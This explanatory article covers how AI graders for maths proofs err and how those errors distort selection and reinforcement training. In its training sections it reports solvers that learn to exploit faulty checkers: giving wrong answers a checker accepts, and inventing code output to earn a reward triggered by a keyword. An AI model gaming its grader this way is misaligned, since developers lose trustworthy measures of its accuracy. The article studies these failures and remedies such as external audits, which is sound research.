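Accepting wrong proofs and rejecting correct ones both distort the scores of a benchmark built from published theorems. Such a benchmark already has reference proofs, so giving these to the grader and using a moderate voting rule, such as three out of four votes, suits it well. A cheap model may be good enough. The developers should still have experts mark a sample, because a grader that is equally lenient with every solver will produce plausible rankings but inflated scores.

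With homework, by contrast, most of the solutions may be correct, so rejecting a solution whenever any single grading pass rejects it would send many pupils back to correct work. A marking scheme is more useful here because it allows partial credit, but the teacher should first test the grader with and without it on a few solutions already marked by hand. For Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, this test would have shown that the scheme made the grading worse. If the grader is too generous only when it has the scheme, having it argue for each grade is worth the extra calls.

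A mathematician with a new proof has no reference solution and a strong reason to fear a missed error. Expanding every step, or rejecting the proof after any objection, makes sense if the grader is strong and the mathematician reads each objection. A false alarm about an unstated convention then takes a few minutes to check, and adding a sentence to the proof may resolve it.

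## What happens when grades are used to select or train solutions?

Researchers usually measure a grader's error rates on a fixed set of solutions, but a grader that does well on that set can do badly when it is used to select solutions or train a solver. Some systems keep only the solutions their grader accepts, and others train a solver to write more solutions that the grader accepts. Both favour any solution the grader accepts, including flawed ones it accepts by mistake.

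### Retrying until a solution passes

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and a solver makes fresh attempts at a problem until one is accepted. If 20% of attempts are correct, then out of 1,000 attempts the grader accepts 190 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. About 70% of accepted solutions are therefore correct. If only 2% of attempts are correct, the grader accepts 19 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so about 16% of accepted solutions are correct.

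Allowing more attempts doesn't change the chance that an accepted solution is right, which stays at 70% in the first case and 16% in the second. The solver needs about four attempts on average to get a solution accepted in the first case and about nine in the second. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this ceiling on programming problems, with automatic tests as the grader. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed a more thorough set. Many of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

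When a system works on many problems, the solutions it accepts on later attempts are also less likely to be right than those it accepts early, because the problems still unsolved are mostly hard. Suppose the solver gets 20% of attempts right on half the problems and 2% on the other half. Then 54% of the solutions that pass on the first attempt are right, compared with 32% of those that pass on the tenth. When Stroebl and colleagues penalised accepting a faulty program, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below 10, even if attempts were free.

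The odds that an accepted solution is right are the odds for a single attempt multiplied by the ratio of the grader's acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions, which here is 95 ÷ 10 = 9.5. A very strict grader that accepts 50% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 50, although its balanced accuracy is only 74.5%, compared with 92.5% for the first grader. When 2% of attempts are right, about 51% of the solutions the strict grader accepts are right, compared with 16% for the first. The solver needs about 50 attempts to get a solution accepted, instead of nine. Balanced accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the solver can easily try again, because a false rejection only leads to another attempt.

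### Revising until a solution passes

Many systems have the solver revise its work in response to the grader's comments instead of starting again. This removes only the errors that the grader detects. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, use the term "cognitive well" for cases where the solver and grader settle on a wrong solution that both treat as basically correct.

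The main example is an earlier system that accepts a proof after its own grader has passed it five times. On 28 of the 30 advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, the system produced a proof that got full marks all five times, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. Human experts scored the system at 24%.

The system could run up to 100 times on each problem until a proof passed. Dang and colleagues also tried a single run, which accepted proofs for only 15 problems, and the benchmark's own model grader gave 14 of them full marks. This is consistent with retries adding false acceptances, since they go to the problems that are still unsolved, although the benchmark's grader may also have missed some errors. In the one clear false acceptance, the solution contained proofs of two partial results and a statement that the solver could not finish the problem. The system's grader accepted this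 solution in 6 of 20 further tests, and in none of 20 after the researchers deleted that statement. The grader apparently checked whether the partial results were true instead of whether they solved the problem.

Dang and colleagues also distrust a grader's scores as a measure of progress. A grader that can't solve the problem may detect a gap but can't determine whether filling it would take one line or a new idea, so it can't reliably set the number of points to deduct. A promising new approach can lower the score because it exposes difficulties that the old one never reached. They think a grader is better suited to deciding whether a proof is complete and correct.

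Their system limits the grader's feedback to a short list of mistakes and has the solver settle doubtful claims separately:

1. The solver writes about four proofs, and the system accepts one only if it gets full marks in three separate gradings.
2. If none passes, a model picks out unproved statements on which the best attempts depend.
3. Fresh copies of the solver try to prove each statement and its negation, without seeing the proof it came from.
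4. The system gives any results they prove to the next round of solvers, except for one that starts from scratch.

In one problem, the key statement was that for every α between 0 and 1, some odd number n does not divide ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. A solver can work on this statement without being given the original problem. If it disproves such a statement, the next solvers have a reason to abandon the approach.

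With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the 30 advanced problems, at about $9 per problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.7% with the system and 23.8% in a single attempt. These scores came from the benchmark's model grader, which has reference solutions. Human experts marked two runs with earlier Gemini models, and their marks were close to the model grader's.

Separating the doubtful claims seems to account for much of the gain. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55%. A version without this step scored 34.3%, even though it was allowed as much computation on every problem as the full system used on its hardest one. Judging by ten repeated runs with a cheaper model, scores typically vary by about five points, so the 21-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

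It is less clear that hiding the original proof matters. The solver settled 30 of 73 statements when it saw them alone, and 25 when it also saw earlier attempts at the main problem. Between the two conditions, 20 of the 30 successes became failures, which Dang and colleagues emphasise, but 15 of the 43 failures must also have become successes. Random variation could easily produce a split of 20 to 15.

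The same study shows why a more accurate grader can be worse for selection. On 1,000 proofs with human grades, the system's strict grader passed 17.2% of the flawed proofs and failed 26.1% of the sound ones. When it was also given three of the system's attempts at each problem, it passed 26.9% of the flawed proofs and failed only 8.8% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy rose from 78% to 82%, but the system apparently did worse with this version. The grader had passed sound proofs at 4.3 times the rate of flawed ones, and that ratio fell to 3.4.

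### Accurate criticism that the solver ignores

A grader's comments help only if the solver acts on them. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems. In a pipeline, one copy plans, another solves and a third reviews the answer. In a group discussion, three copies work on a shared answer and all must approve it. Each system is told whether its submitted answer is right and can try again if it isn't.

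| Measure | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that led to a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of successful repair after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers left alone after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved on the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

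The pipeline had the more accurate reviewer but solved fewer problems, because its solver usually kept its old answer even when the criticism was right. This also made the solver less likely to abandon a correct answer when the criticism was wrong. Some of the difference comes from the rules, since a group that needs unanimous approval can't easily submit an answer that one member has rejected. The group also generated about 54% more text, which may have helped.

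Yang and colleagues then changed how the pipeline's solver received criticism. When it had to acknowledge each comment, it changed its answer after only 17.5% of useful criticisms, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. When the comments appeared directly in its working text, the share rose to 86.3%, even though the solver acted on only 22.7% of useful criticisms, compared with 33.6% originally. How often the solver acts on criticism therefore can't fully explain the difference in accuracy. In a smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, the pipeline again had the more accurate reviewer and acted on far less of its useful criticism (9.2% against 74.2%), but the ranking of the systems changed.

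### How grader errors weaken or distort training

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for maths, a solver writes several solutions to each problem, a grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded kinds of solution more likely. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the average reward when the grader makes mistakes:

E[reward | r*] = p + (1 − p − q) r*

Here r* is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, p is the false acceptance rate, and q is the false rejection rate. A wrong solution receives an average reward of p, and a right one receives 1 − q. The solver can learn from the difference, 1 − p − q. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.05, as in the retry example, right solutions average 0.95 and wrong ones 0.10, a difference of 0.85. The p at the front of the formula has little effect, because training compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem.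 The difference also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is zero for a grader that does no better than chance.

Random grading errors mostly weaken the training signal. The grader rewards some wrong solutions, but they have nothing in common for the solver to learn, and correct solutions still receive higher rewards on average. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the problems. It reached 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

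If the grader makes systematic errors, the solver can learn to produce the wrong solutions it accepts. The formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that errors depend only on whether a solution is right. Suppose the grader always accepts one kind of wrong solution, such as a proof that omits a certain case, and rejects all other wrong solutions. That kind makes up 10% of the wrong solutions at first, so the initial error rates are the same as before. Suppose also that after each round of training, the solver produces each kind of solution in the same proportion as it appeared among those the grader last accepted.

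| Training round | Right, random errors | Accepted, random errors | Right, systematic errors | Accepted, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 27% | 20% | 27% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 96% |
| 2 | 96% | 91% | 69% | 97% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 95% | 68% | 97% |

When the grader's errors are systematic, accuracy stalls at about 70% and then falls, because the grader still rejects some right solutions but always accepts certain wrong ones. Its false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 100%, even though the grader hasn't changed, because the solver stops writing the wrong solutions that the grader would catch. To someone who watched only the reward, this training run would seem to be going better than the one with random errors.

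### When reward and accuracy part

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that reward and accuracy diverged in real maths training. They first tested rule-based answer-checkers, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of right ones, for example by failing to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The checkers rejected more right answers from stronger solvers, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

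A small language model then rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. On one fixed set of answers, model checkers raised the share of correct answers recognised as correct from 84% to 92%. After training with the combined checker, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone.

The team then trained a model specifically to check answers. It accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49% before this training. When it accepted an answer, it was also slightly more likely to be right. But when it was used to train a solver, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, and accuracy as judged by GPT-4o later fell steeply. The solver had learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted. The solver's best benchmark average was 55.6%, barely higher than with the rules alone.

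The checker without special training caused no such trouble in this experiment, although separate tests showed that it was also easy to fool. Huang and colleagues suspect that their solver was too weak to find the checker's flaws, so a stronger solver might have exploited them. A different type of checker, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, was much harder to fool. In one training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's judgements.

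Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied which errors do the most damage by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with particular errors planted in an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting right answers in a common format had a similar effect, because the models learned to use another format. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese before its arithmetic improved.

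False acceptances did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models were soon rewarded for almost every attempt and stopped improving. In another test, the checker accepted any response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that the models' accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% when they were trained with an accurate checker. The models could put "Certainly" in front of an ordinary solution, but "python" led them to write code and make up its output.

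The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly right answers that the checker accepted by limiting it to one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made the results worse, probably because the models learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set is still a rough guide to whether it will help train a solver. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, graders with an accuracy of 81% or less made the solver worse, while graders at 92% or more improved it. But a solver's improvement doesn't prove that the grader was accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, and one possibility is that the model had already seen the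 test problems. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a solver, 44 used a Qwen model, so their results may not apply well to other models.

### Training on proof grades

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) offers encouraging evidence that a model grader can also supply a useful reward for proofs. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Olympiad proofs. It first imitated proofs by a much larger model, then learned from grades that GPT-OSS-20B gave using a marking scheme for each problem.

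This second stage raised the solver's score on ProofBench from 33.3% to 44.9%, but on IMO-ProofBench only from 39.5% to 40.0%. A different model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded these tests, which makes it less likely that the solver had merely learned what its training grader rewards. The solver also improved from 57.5% to 67.5% on problems with short final answers, although its training included no such problems. A team member with long experience of judging model-written proofs read a sample, found no clear evidence that the solver was exploiting the Gemini grader, and seriously disagreed with that grader about only one problem. These checks don't rule out subtler faults that both graders miss.

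A developer can also improve the grader as the solver changes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that alternates between training the grader and using it to train the solver. A meta-verifier checks whether the faults the grader reports are real. The grader also learns from newer proofs that are harder to judge, which the system labels automatically by using more computation. This should reduce the risk that the solver's proofs become too hard for the grader to judge, but the grader and the labelling process could still share some errors.

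### Checking the grader from outside

A developer can't tell from the rewards whether a grader has accepted wrong solutions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a grader that never rejects a right solution. If the grader accepts the same solutions in two cases, one where they are all right and one where a third are wrong, the rewards and the whole training record are identical, so the developer can't use the record to tell which case is real.

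Accuracy can also fall while the reward rises. Suppose the grader at first accepts 60% of solutions, and 10% of those are flawed. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are flawed. The share of all solutions that are both accepted and right has fallen from 54% to 48%.

Moya and colleagues therefore audit some of the accepted solutions to find out which are right, then use the results to train the solver away from flawed ones. In an experiment with a language model, this reduced the number of wrong solutions that were accepted and increased the number of correct responses.

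Egashira and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker at one training step in ten was mostly enough when accuracy would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required it at every second step. The models usually kept the habit that the faulty checker wrongly accepted and combined it with correct work, so if the perfect checks stopped, the faulty checker would again reward them whether or not their answers were right.

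For proofs, the outside check could come from human experts or from a grader that has a reference solution and is not used in training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of the training grader's error rates on the solver's own work at the start and end of training. An increase in false acceptances would show that the solver had come to make more of the errors that the grader misses, even if the grader's score on a fixed set of solutions had stayed the same.
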